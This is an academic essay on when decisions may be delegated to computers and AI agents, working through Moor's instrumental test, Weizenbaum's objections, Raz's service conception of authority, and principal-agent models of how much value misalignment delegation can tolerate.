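# When delegating decisions to machines is justified, and why decisions about basic values may be an exception

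## What does it mean for a machine to make a decision?

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) asked whether people should keep some decisions from computers, however capable computers become. He answered that people may let a computer decide wherever this promotes their goals and values better than the alternatives would. His one exception was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which of them take priority.

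When Moor wrote, the available examples were programs that played board games or advised doctors on antibiotics. People now give far more open-ended work to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks for someone. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes delegation as an increasingly prominent way of working with them. In a typical case from *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), a laboratory assigns an agent to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. Such an agent may read the logs, change the settings and restart a service. Whether it has decided anything by doing so, and what exactly the laboratory has handed over, depends on what we mean by words such as "decide" and "delegate".

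### Two senses of deciding

A sceptic might reject Moor's question by arguing that computers cannot decide anything. Moor answered this objection by distinguishing two senses of "decide". In the narrow sense, to decide is just to select a course of action. Someone who picks a card during a card trick has decided in this sense, whatever happened beforehand. In the broad sense, deciding also includes the work before the selection, such as identifying the possible actions and comparing them. The sceptic can accept that computers decide in the narrow sense, since even a coin toss does that, and still deny that they decide in the broad sense.

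Moor's counterexample is a program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel that played checkers (draughts). No machine could play the game by exploring every line. Samuel put the number of possible choices at about 10^40, which would take 10^21 centuries to examine at three choices per nanosecond. The program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a polynomial, in the simplest case a weighted sum:

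$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each *x* measures a feature of the board, and each *w* sets how much that feature counts. Suppose there are only two features, extra pieces with a weight of 5 and control of the centre with a weight of 2. A position with one extra piece and a centre score of 0 scores 5. A position with no extra pieces and a centre score of 3 scores 6, so the program favours the second position. Over many games, some against itself, Samuel's program adjusted the weights and tried new features from a stored list. It started as a poor player and, by Moor's account, improved until it beat a human champion.

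Moor considers the program a clear example of deciding in the broad sense, because it works out which moves are available, evaluates them and selects one on that basis. Its use of arithmetic is no reason to deny that it decides, since a person could play by the same polynomial, only much more slowly.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that a chess computer fits the format of decision theory well enough, but that this does not make it an agent that chooses. We can explain its moves, like the behaviour of a thermostat, without mentioning choice, and by some standards that explanation is simpler. We often can't explain human behaviour that way. The objection is fair as a point about agency, but it weakens Moor's case less than it seems to. A thermostat controls the heating whether or not it chooses anything, and Moor's practical reason for speaking of computer decisions was that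 people who refuse to do so tend to underrate how much control they are giving away.

Another sceptical argument is that deciding requires consciousness. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that agency implies an intention of one's own and a moment of conscious decision, whereas developers set the "intentions" of AI systems from outside. Moor argued against the consciousness requirement using everyday cases. People choose food and clothes without any idea why, and drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. Because people can decide with anything from full awareness to none, Moor concluded that awareness is not essential to deciding.

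The cases support a weaker conclusion than the one Moor drew. The distracted driver is a conscious being who could have paid attention, so the example shows that a particular decision can be unconscious, but not that something which is never conscious can decide. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) treats it as an open question whether agency requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience, while *Can AI systems have free will?* holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) avoids the dispute by calling a system an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. This definition is enough for questions about delegation. A hospital considering whether to let software set drug doses needs to know how the software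 selects a dose and what happens to the patients, and it can find out both without a theory of consciousness.

### Ability and power

Moor rejected another objection, that computers never decide because people use them to decide. He thought it confused the ability to make decisions with the power to make them, which requires the right position and authority. Many Americans may be able to make the decisions a president makes, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Although voters use the president to make decisions, the president still makes them.

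A machine's ability to choose well is separate from its power over the outcome. A chess engine that finds the winning move while a commentator analyses a match has no power over the match. A faulty thermostat has complete power over the heating, even though it has hardly any ability to regulate the temperature.

Delegating a decision to a machine, in the sense that matters for Moor's question, gives the machine the power to settle it but does not make the machine better at deciding. Recent writers disagree about what else is transferred. *Babysitting AI Agents* defines delegation as a transfer of authority to carry out a task, whereas *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes responsibility and accountability. Moor would have resisted the wider definition for the machines of 1979, which could cause a bad outcome without being legally or morally responsible for it. "One cannot sue a computer,"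 as he put it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* adds a reason to think this matters in practice. A scientist in charge of a simulation knows that a mistake may affect her own future, which makes her more careful beforehand. When an AI agent makes the mistake, the people and institutions around it respond, but the process that selected the action has nothing at stake.

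This also partly answers a worry in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that talk of machine agency diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build and deploy the systems. If a machine's power has to be given to it, we can ask the person or body that gave it why they did so.

Machines can be given different amounts of power over a decision. A navigation app only gives advice, proposing a route that the driver is free to ignore. Other systems make decisions that a person must approve. A bank's software, for example, might select which loan applications to refuse, but an officer must sign each refusal before it goes out. An airbag controller makes decisions that the driver cannot override, because it deploys the airbag within milliseconds of a crash.

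Engineers have long used scales to describe the levels between full human control and full automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. Unlike an override, the switch stops the agent altogether and doesn't let the user replace one bad decision with a better one.

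A person can also keep the formal power to decide while the software makes the decision in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to keep users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals as an open problem for the approver level. A loan officer who signs three hundred refusals in a morning has in effect delegated those decisions to the software. Even a careful officer starts from the option the software presents.

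### Means, ends and basic values

Moor's exception for basic values relies on an old distinction between means and ends. A means is something a person wants for the sake of something else, which is the end. A bus ticket has instrumental value because it gets the passenger somewhere. An evening with an old friend has final value because people want it for itself. Many things have both kinds of value, such as a morning swim that is enjoyable and also good for the heart.

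Basic values are things people want for no further purpose and use to judge other things. A person might buy a ticket to get to the dentist, see the dentist to have a tooth mended, and have the tooth mended to be free of pain. Someone who then asks what being free of pain is for has misunderstood something. Moor's examples of basic values include human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth and understanding. Something can have final value without being basic, since a person may love the taste of oranges for its own sake and never judge a job or a law by it.

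People who share the same basic values can still rank them differently. For example, a dying father's family may have to decide whether he has another round of chemotherapy, which may give him some extra weeks but will make him sick. Choosing the hospital that can give the treatment most safely is a decision about means, but weighing those weeks against the suffering is a decision about priorities among basic values, so it falls under Moor's exception. The exception exists because people judge a machine's decisions by their basic values and have nothing further by which to judge its choice of the values themselves.

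### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead drew the line around whole kinds of human work. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in a typed sentence and turned the sentence back into a question. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. According to *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. Some psychiatrists later proposed using such programs with patients.

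In the book that followed, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepts a good deal of automation. In passages that Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes at length, he calls it appropriate to let an autopilot keep an aircraft on course. He grants that a computer could also interview people who come to a psychiatric clinic and write up their profiles, but he thinks what matters is whether it should, not whether it can. Similarly, he thinks a computer might sometimes reach the right verdict in court, but inevitably on "bases no human being should be willing to accept".

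Weizenbaum held that people know some things through having a human body, and others only through having been treated as human beings by others. He thought such knowledge loses something essential when it is put into symbols. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Bruce Buchanan (1976), a computer scientist at Stanford, reduced the book to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan found the first premise hard to apply, since it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous units, as in an election.

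Moor objected to the inference that a computer is unfit to make decisions about people because it is alien to them. On Moor's reading, Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from abroad may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that never catches an infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. John McCarthy, the AI researcher whose review of the book had started a quarrel with Weizenbaum, made a similar point in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He noted that people who are deaf and blind form views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's, despite their very different experience. Moor added that Weizenbaum never made clear whether the unacceptable "bases" were a computer's inner workings or the reasons it could offer, and hadn't shown that either was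 always unacceptable.

The visiting physician and the deaf-blind person both have human bodies and grew up among other people, and Weizenbaum thought a machine would lack both. The infection is a better analogy, because most of what matters in treating it (laboratory results, allergies, the site of the infection) can go into a file. The dispute is over whether the same is true of a sentencing hearing. Moor claimed only that computers do not necessarily fail at such work, which seems right.

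Moor's reply leaves the other half of Weizenbaum's case unanswered. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain, but he opposed machine psychotherapy even if it were to "cure" people. He pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as objects, and that the resulting image of what it is to be human would do great harm to the whole culture. Even a therapy program with a perfect record would not address that fear. Moor conceded that there may be good reasons to deny power to a competent outsider, but he did not discuss them in his reply to Weizenbaum.

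Moor could count damage to people's self-image as one consequence of letting computers decide. Weizenbaum's claim would then be a prediction, which he offered as a belief and a fear, without evidence from patients. Front Porch Republic cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media in which over half of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 31% of those users found it at least as satisfying as talking to people. These figures show that many people are willing to talk to machines, but not how the habit affects their idea of themselves. Weizenbaum would probably have seen the figures as a symptom of the damage he feared. Other passages in his book don't fit into a calculation of consequences, such as "Respect, understanding, and love are not technical problems." If a defendant is owed the judgement of a fellow human being, even a machine with a better record of verdicts would not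 meet that obligation.

Moor also stipulates that the computers he discusses are not persons, so that he can address decision making without raising questions of civil rights. He explains in a note that no single one of them would have enough variety of abilities, "among other things", to count as a person. This assumption is harder to make about agents that take on a broad and open-ended range of tasks than about a checkers program. Still, variety alone would not make a machine a person, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* treats agency as only the first of its conditions for personhood. If some machine did turn out to be a person, it might bear responsibility for its decisions, and a test based only on human goals would leave out its own stake in the result.

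## When does serving human goals justify handing over a decision?

Moor proposed an instrumental test for delegating a decision to a computer, based on whether having the computer decide in that particular situation would promote our values and accomplish our goals better than having a human decide. The answer depends partly on how well the computer makes the decision and partly on the other effects of having it decide, such as the time people save or the control they lose.

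Moor gave no formula, but the comparison has a simple form. Let *Q* stand for the expected value of the decisions themselves, and *R* for the expected value of everything else about the arrangement, both judged by our own goals and values. Giving a decision to a machine *M* passes the test if, for every available alternative *A*,

$$Q_M + R_M > Q_A + R_A$$

Suppose a head nurse spends six hours a week writing a ward's rota. About two clashes slip through, and each takes an hour to sort out, for a total of eight hours. A scheduling program takes none of the nurse's time but leaves five clashes, which take five hours to sort out. The program is the better choice even though it makes more mistakes. On a ward where each clash does three times as much damage, the totals are equivalent to twelve hours for the nurse and fifteen for the program, so the nurse is the better choice. This is why Moor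 told people to apply the test to particular situations.

Moor compared the computer only with a human decision maker, not with arrangements that combine the two. If the program drafts the rota and the nurse spends an hour reducing the clashes to two, the total is three hours on one ward and seven on the other. This arrangement does better than either the nurse or the program alone.

The test also needs a settled idea of what counts as better. Some defenders of automated legal decisions argue that people have a right only to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this the Better Decision Argument and objects that it assumes we know what "better" is. Even if a self-driving car could predict exactly whom each manoeuvre would injure, its designers might not know which one it should choose. Moor's test has the same limitation, which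 he acknowledged. He took our basic values and the priorities among them as given, so the test cannot be applied where people have not settled them.

### The three rules Moor rejected

Moor considered three simpler rules, which he called "dubious maxims". Each says that computers should never make a certain kind of decision, so one good counterexample refutes it.

Moor saw the appeal of a rule that computers should never make decisions people want to make themselves, but he thought other things could outweigh the pleasure and freedom of deciding. A computer could competently choose which shoe someone puts on first in the morning, but the intrusion would make that person's life worse. If a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than people do, however, and so save many lives and prevent much suffering, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide.

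The medical example does not quite support that conclusion. In Moor's description, the computer's "diagnosis and suggestions for treatment" save the lives, and people can take suggestions without giving up the decision. For the example to work, Moor must also assume that they would often reject good advice. Some doctors might, and a doctor's wish to make the choice matters little compared with patients' lives. The case is harder when the patient wants to choose. Doctors ordinarily respect a competent adult's refusal of an operation, even if the operation would probably save her life. So the example refutes the rule for decisions about other people, but less clearly for people's decisions about themselves.

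Another rule would bar computers from making any decision that people can make more competently. Moor replied that some activities, such as certain factory jobs or prolonged space travel, are so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that sparing people from them is worth some loss of competence. Space travel is a convincing example. A geologist on a distant planet would probably choose rocks better than a robotic rover would, but sending the rover puts nobody's life at risk.

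The factory case is less clear. An inspector who beats the machine in the first hour may do worse than it over a whole shift. The machine is then more competent overall, so the rule already allows it to take over. If the inspector stays better all day, replacing her spares her the tedium, but she may lose her job and customers get more faulty goods. Moor's conclusion might still be right, but it depends on how we weigh the inspector's relief against the customers' loss.

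Moor thought the most plausible limit on computer decision-making was that people should always be able to override a computer. His counterexample, which was hypothetical in 1979, was driving. Suppose human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, computers drive with far fewer deaths, and the accident rate soars when people override them. Moor concluded that there would then be a persuasive case for removing the override. Kerr and Millar (2019), in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, similarly argue that "expert robots" that consistently outperform people should sometimes have the authority to decide even when human experts disagree with them, especially when there is little time and a lot of information to process.

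Moor's argument works if overriding the computer causes more deaths than leaving it in control in the same emergencies. A high accident rate after overrides would not be enough to prove this. People mostly take the wheel when something already looks wrong, so those journeys would have more accidents even if every intervention helped.

Even then, it removes only the driver's power over individual decisions. A city could still take the cars off the road if their record got worse. Moor held that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why it is better to use one, and asking would serve little purpose if nobody could act on the answers.

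He also warned that economic incentives could discourage people from asking. The rules he rejected therefore have some use as defaults. A company that would save money by automating a decision is a poor judge of when to make an exception, and it might do less harm by following an imperfect rule than by judging each case itself.

### Raz on legitimate authority

A machine that nobody may override has something like authority over the people it decides for. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of when authority is justified, the "service conception", which he revised in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). On this account, as Kirby (2017) describes it in *The Service Conception*, an authority can create duties by giving commands. A legitimate command gives people a reason to obey and a reason not to act on the considerations against obeying. The command therefore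 replaces most of a person's own list of pros and cons, rather than being added to it.

Raz's "normal justification thesis" gives a condition for when handing over a decision is acceptable. An authority is legitimate for a person if she would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway by trying to follow its directives than by not doing so. For example, a woman with diabetes might calculate her own insulin doses or let a program set them. She has good reasons to keep her blood sugar within safe limits, whatever dose the program sets. If she does this more reliably by following the program than by calculating for herself, the program meets Raz's condition.

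Raz adds an independence condition, which restricts the thesis to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Insulin doses are probably such a matter, but choosing a husband is not, even if a matching program had an excellent record. Kirby explains the condition using Raz's idea of autonomy. People partly create what is valuable for them by committing to projects and relationships, so some of the reasons for marrying a particular man don't exist until a woman has chosen him, and the program can't use them. Raz accepts that other reasons can outweigh autonomy. Two people could accept his condition and still disagree about whether it protects a patient's choice of cancer treatment.

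Raz and Moor both justify power by the good it does for people, but Moor measures that good by the goals and values we hold, while Raz measures it by the reasons a person really has. On his view, she can be mistaken about these reasons. A man who sees no point in saving for old age may still have a reason to save. We also have to ask Raz's question about particular people and matters. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses law and generative AI, describes authority as a relation between an authority and its subjects, within a certain scope. The insulin program could have authority over a newly diagnosed patient but not over a specialist who calculates doses better than it does, and it would have no authority over what either of them eats for dinner.

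A numerical example illustrates the case for letting directives replace a person's own reasons. Suppose a machine answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree about 230 times, and the machine will be right in about 190 of those cases and the person in about 40. If the person overrules the machine whenever they disagree, her accuracy will be 80% instead of 95%. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this the track-record argument for the view that a reliable AI system's output should replace the user's own reasons for a belief.

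Lange rejects that view, because the user might be able to recognise some of the 40 cases. He proposes that people defer by default but hold back under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system has plausibly not considered.

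A doctor who knows that her patient secretly stopped taking his tablets last week would meet the last condition. In a related point about the law, *Against Deference to Authority* argues that a habit of obeying, which people can still break for good reason, is likely to have better results than excluding their own reasons altogether.

Lange's conditions concern beliefs, but they also help in applying Moor's rule about overrides. The driver of a fast-moving car rarely has time to check whether any of the conditions applies, so the case for removing the override still holds if the evidence supports it. A doctor planning treatment over several days does have time to check, and she should be able to overrule the machine if she finds that one applies.

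### Can an algorithm have authority?

Raz wrote about governments and other human authorities. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's thesis to government decisions made with AI. Cyr distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A program that predicts which buildings are likely to catch fire might have theoretical authority. An owner would have a duty to close a building because of its prediction only if the program had practical authority.

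Moving from serving people's goals to having authority over them is harder for a machine than for an official. Raz also requires an authority to try to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects and to base its directives on that attempt. According to *The Death of the Legal Author*, his conditions for claiming authority include the capacity to know moral reasons and act on them. An insulin program lacks that capacity, however much its users benefit. A defender of Raz could say that the authority belongs to the doctors who chose the program, and that the program is only their instrument. This seems the better reading, and it keeps attention on the people who gave the machine its power.

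The philosopher John Danaher argues that a political system governed by algorithms would be illegitimate because its decisions are opaque. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the obligations owed to the public. It adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by those obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards apply to them with less force. This may be true of the algorithm, but the people who install it keep their own obligations. A minister who owes citizens reasons for a decision, for example, still owes them after buying software to make it.

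In his 2006 article, Raz adds that people subject to an authority must be able to know that it is legitimate. Kirby argues that this requirement makes Raz's work inconsistent. It fits his claim that people still rely on their own judgement when they accept an authority, but it conflicts with his support for governments that promote the good even among citizens with false beliefs about it. If the requirement stands, better decisions are not enough to make a machine's authority legitimate. A program might satisfy the normal justification thesis, but if its developer kept the test results secret, patients would have no way to find out.

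### Better decisions and the right to make them

Moor's test and Raz's normal justification thesis both justify power largely by its results, but critics have argued that results are not enough. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* likewise rejects Raz's thesis as a test of whether a democracy is legitimate.

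In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) imagine that you are an excellent investor with a friend you care about, who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You would make better decisions about his money than he does, but this does not entitle you to make them. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish who may hold power from how they should use it and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency are about how someone uses power, so even perfect accuracy, fairness and efficiency would not establish who is entitled to hold it.

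A defender of Moor can reply that people value freedom and enjoyment, so these belong among the outcomes. Moor himself counted them in the shoe example. Your friend would resent losing control of his money, and he would never learn to manage it. These harms go into *R*, and they may be large enough that your takeover fails the test.

The reply works in many cases, but it makes your friend's right to decide depend on whether the benefits outweigh the harms. If you redirected his investments without his ever noticing, he would feel no resentment, and on this view a large enough financial gain would outweigh his lost freedom. Most people would still think you had wronged him, because it was his money. The defender could count this wrong as a very bad consequence, but we can only recognise it as a wrong if we already know that the decision was his to make, and comparing the outcomes doesn't tell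 us that.

Outcomes still matter under this objection. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that good ends can sometimes make it permissible to use illegitimate power. The apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, for example, but it had an overriding reason to enforce the law against murder. People also have the right to delegate decisions about their own lives, as when your friend asks you to manage his money, and Moor's test helps them do it wisely. The test is incomplete when some people delegate decisions about others.

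### Whose goals count?

Moor wrote of "our" goals and values, which suggests that the people who delegate a decision and the people it affects share them. But an insurer's goals and values may differ from its customers'. Software that refuses doubtful claims could serve the insurer's goals well, and a claimant with a genuine loss could still have no reason to accept its decision.

If only the insurer's goals counted, the test would just be a guide to profitable automation. Moor clearly meant something broader, since his basic values include human life and happiness in general. The obvious alternative is to add up the effects on everyone.

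Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and new software saves each of them £20 a year in premiums. Each year it also wrongly refuses claims from ten customers, who lose £1,500 each. Together, the customers save £20,000 and lose £15,000 a year, so the software passes the test if we only add up the money. But the ten might object that they are paying for everyone else's savings.

How strong their objection is depends on who was at risk. If every customer had the same 1% chance of a wrongful refusal, each faced an expected loss of £15 and saved £20. They could all have had reason to accept the software in advance, although a cautious customer might still prefer to pay more to avoid the risk. But suppose all ten refusals fall on a group of 50 people with a rare illness that the software misreads. Each of them has a 20% chance of losing £1,500, so each faces an expected loss of £300 and still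 saves only £20. Total losses and savings are the same as before, but these 50 customers have no such reason to accept the software.

This is a reason to ask whether a delegation can be justified to each person it affects. Raz's thesis offers one way to do this, since it concerns the reasons of each person subject to an authority. These reasons are not limited to self-interest. For example, a claimant may have a duty not to take money she isn't owed. But the thesis fits the insurance case awkwardly, because refusing a claim mainly settles what the claimant receives, not what she should do. The book chapter *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* uses an account of autonomy to evaluate algorithms that assess defendants or teachers. It focuses on what the people subject to such a system could reasonably accept.

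One difficulty is that reasonable people disagree. The political philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason requires a society's basic rules to rest on reasons that no reasonable citizen would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such reasons can settle the details of automated decisions. For example, courts that use software to predict reoffending have to choose between detaining more people who would not have reoffended and releasing more who will. People can agree that citizens are equal and that courts should follow the law, and still disagree about that choice. Explaining the software doesn't resolve the disagreement either. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that automated decisions need reasons that justify them, and that explaining how a system reached a decision does not make it just.

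Another approach is to ask people for their consent. The insurer could say that its customers agreed to the software when they signed their policies. But consent has to be informed and voluntary, as Stone and Mittelstadt point out, and few customers know how such software works. If every insurer uses it, customers can avoid it only by going without insurance. Poorer people tend to have fewer alternatives, so their consent is often the least voluntary. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify automating low-stakes decisions.

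They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who holds power and on what terms. This answers the complaint that some people are simply ruling over others, though it does not guarantee good decisions. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) similarly argues that the authority to make a particular public health decision belonged to the public health bodies of democratic countries, even if the people who made it weighed the values correctly. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) adds that members of a community must be able to determine whether those in power are using it legitimately, so the powerful must explain their decisions and the software behind them.

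Some automated decisions don't need a new vote. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that many companies already have legitimate powers under existing law, including the power to set insurance premiums. They are concerned about new power, such as the influence Northpointe gained over pretrial detention when courts began to use its risk-assessment software, COMPAS. An insurer that buys claims software may create the same problem. The law already allows the insurer to assess claims, but may never have authorised the software company to decide what makes a claim suspicious.

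## How good must a machine be if its values differ from ours?

A machine may act on slightly different values from those of the people it decides for, even when everyone agrees on whose goals it should serve. This difference is called misalignment. For example, an insurer might think that refusing an honest claim is ten times as bad as paying a false one, while its software treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

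A misaligned machine tends to make worse decisions by our standards, but delegating to it may still be justified. People trust their money to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and their health to doctors who spend less time on each case than the patient would like, because these experts know things they don't. To apply Moor's test to a misaligned machine, we need to know how much extra knowledge makes up for a given difference in values.

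### Knowledge and bias

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies a standard economic model of this trade-off to an investor and a financial adviser. Suppose the investor should put a share *x* of her savings into a fund. The adviser knows *x*, but he earns commission on the amount she invests, so he always prefers a larger share, *x* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. The investor knows only that *x* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If she invests a share *a*, her loss is (*a* − *x*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

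If the investor decides without help, she does best to invest half her savings. Her average loss is then

$$\int_0^1 \left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

If she lets the adviser decide, he is off by *b* every time and she loses *b*². Delegation is therefore better when

$$b^2 < \tfrac{1}{12}, \quad \text{or} \quad b < \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.29$$

This limit is generous because she knows so little about *x*. An adviser who always invests an extra quarter of her savings still does better for her than her own guess. If she already knew that *x* was between 0.4 and 0.6, her own guess would lose only about 0.003 on average, and the limit would fall to about 0.06.

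The adviser in this model knows *x* exactly, which few advisers or machines do. Suppose his choices also contain random errors with a standard deviation of *s*. The average loss from delegating is then *b*² + *s*², so delegation is better only if

$$s < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} - b^2}$$

With no bias, the errors can have a standard deviation of up to 0.29. The limit falls to 0.21 when the bias is 0.2, and to 0.07 when the bias is 0.28. So in this model, a machine has to be more accurate the further its values are from ours, and beyond a certain distance no level of accuracy is enough.

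### Advice, vetoes and limits

The investor could instead ask for advice and make the decision herself. But the adviser expects her to correct for his bias, so he has a reason to exaggerate, and she can believe only vague statements. When *b* is 0.1, the most he can credibly tell her is whether *x* is above or below 0.3. She then invests 0.65 or 0.15 and loses about 0.031 on average, compared with 0.01 if she lets him decide. Ottaviani shows that in this model delegation always beats advice that conveys any information.

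In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found more generally that a person does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for his advice and decide herself, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

This counts against letting people override machines only if the agent slants what he says because he expects a response. If a program reports its honest estimate of *x*, whatever the investor will do with it, she can invest exactly that share and lose nothing, whereas she would still lose *b*² by delegating to a biased program. So the case for delegating rather than asking is weaker for a machine that reports honestly, provided there is time to read the report.

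The investor can also delegate within limits. Her best limit is a cap of 1 − *b* on the share the adviser can invest, which reduces her average loss to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. With a bias of 0.3, her average loss is 0.09 without the cap, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.054 with it. Capped delegation beats guessing for any bias below 0.5, so the cap greatly increases the bias she can tolerate. But she has to know the bias to set the cap correctly.

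In *Optimal limited authority for principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study a decision-maker who can rule out some decisions in advance but cannot promise to follow the agent's recommendation among the rest. Their example is a university that must either give a lecturer tenure or let her go. It cannot defer the decision or offer a pay rise instead, so the department advising it has less reason to distort its report. They find that this arrangement can work better than full delegation when the agent's bias is larger.

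### When the bias is unknown

People who use AI systems rarely know how biased they are. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) therefore treats the bias as something that remains uncertain after training. If the machine has full discretion, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[b^2] = (\mathbb{E}[b])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

The first term is the square of the average bias, and the second measures how unpredictable the bias is. Suppose one machine always has a bias of 0.2, so its expected loss is 0.04. Another has an 80% chance of no bias and a 20% chance of a bias of 0.5. Its average bias is only 0.1, but its expected loss is higher, at 0.05. Training that improves a system's average behaviour can therefore make it less suitable for delegation if the remaining failures become harder to predict.

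*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who weighs the best case against the worst without knowing whether an AI system is aligned. In its medical example, the system has information about whether a patient needs treatment. The balance between the two cases depends partly on what that information could show. If it could move the probability that the patient needs treatment further above one half than below, an aligned system can help more than a misaligned one can mislead. So uncertainty about a machine's values is not always a decisive reason to keep it out of a decision.

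### Delegating every decision

The investor hands over only one kind of decision, but an AI agent with a broader role might have to handle whatever comes up. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model this situation in terms of the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, the alignment of its values, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it. They first ask when a person, whom they call Alice, should be willing to delegate whatever decision problem she faces.

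Suppose first that the machine shares Alice's values and faces the same problems. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, found the exact condition, which they call total trust. Let *X* be any quantity Alice is unsure about, such as next week's rainfall or the profit from a deal. Let $E(X)$ be the machine's estimate of *X*, and let $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stand for Alice's own estimate, based on her probabilities π. Alice totally trusts the machine if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

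$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid E(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

Alice totally trusts the machine if, for any quantity and any number *t*, learning only that the machine's estimate is at least *t* would leave her own estimate at least *t* too. Dorst and colleagues proved that Alice expects to do at least as well by letting the machine decide as by deciding herself, in every possible decision problem, if and only if she totally trusts it.

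Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. She knows that the machine will assign an 80% probability to rain if rain is coming and a 90% probability to dry weather if it isn't. A bet pays £1 for picking the right outcome and costs £1 for picking the wrong one. Alice expects to break even if she picks, but the machine will always pick the winning side. If the machine instead assigned an 80% probability to whatever was not going to happen, it would always pick the losing side, and Alice could not totally trust it.

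Alice can have total trust in the machine without copying its opinions. In this example, she becomes certain of rain when she learns that the machine is 80% confident of it. But total trust must hold for every quantity in the model, and Herrmann and colleagues think people can rarely meet this condition in practice.

The condition becomes still more demanding when the machine may have different values. Let ω be a possible state of the world, and suppose Alice learned exactly what the machine believes and values in that state. Let $U_\omega(a)$ be how good she would then expect an action *a* to be by her own values, and let $V_\omega(a)$ be how good the machine expects it to be by the machine's values. Herrmann and colleagues proved that Alice should be willing to delegate every problem if and only if, for any actions *a* and *b* and every state ω,

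$$\text{if } U_\omega(a) > U_\omega(b), \text{ then } V_\omega(a) > V_\omega(b)$$

In other words, for every pair of actions, if Alice would prefer one once she knew the machine's beliefs and values, the machine must prefer it too. Their beliefs must therefore nearly match as well. If the machine thinks one event is more likely than another, Alice, with that same knowledge, must think the first at least as likely as the second. Their values can be on different scales, because a machine that valued everything twice as much as Alice would still rank actions as she does.

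The theorem relies on four further assumptions:

- The machine is certain of its own beliefs and values.
- When it finds two options equally good, it might choose either.
- Alice prefers at least one guaranteed outcome to another.
- Any two actions can be combined into a plan to take one if a certain event happens and the other if it doesn't.

The last assumption is what makes the condition so strict, because it means that "every problem" includes problems built around a particular disagreement.

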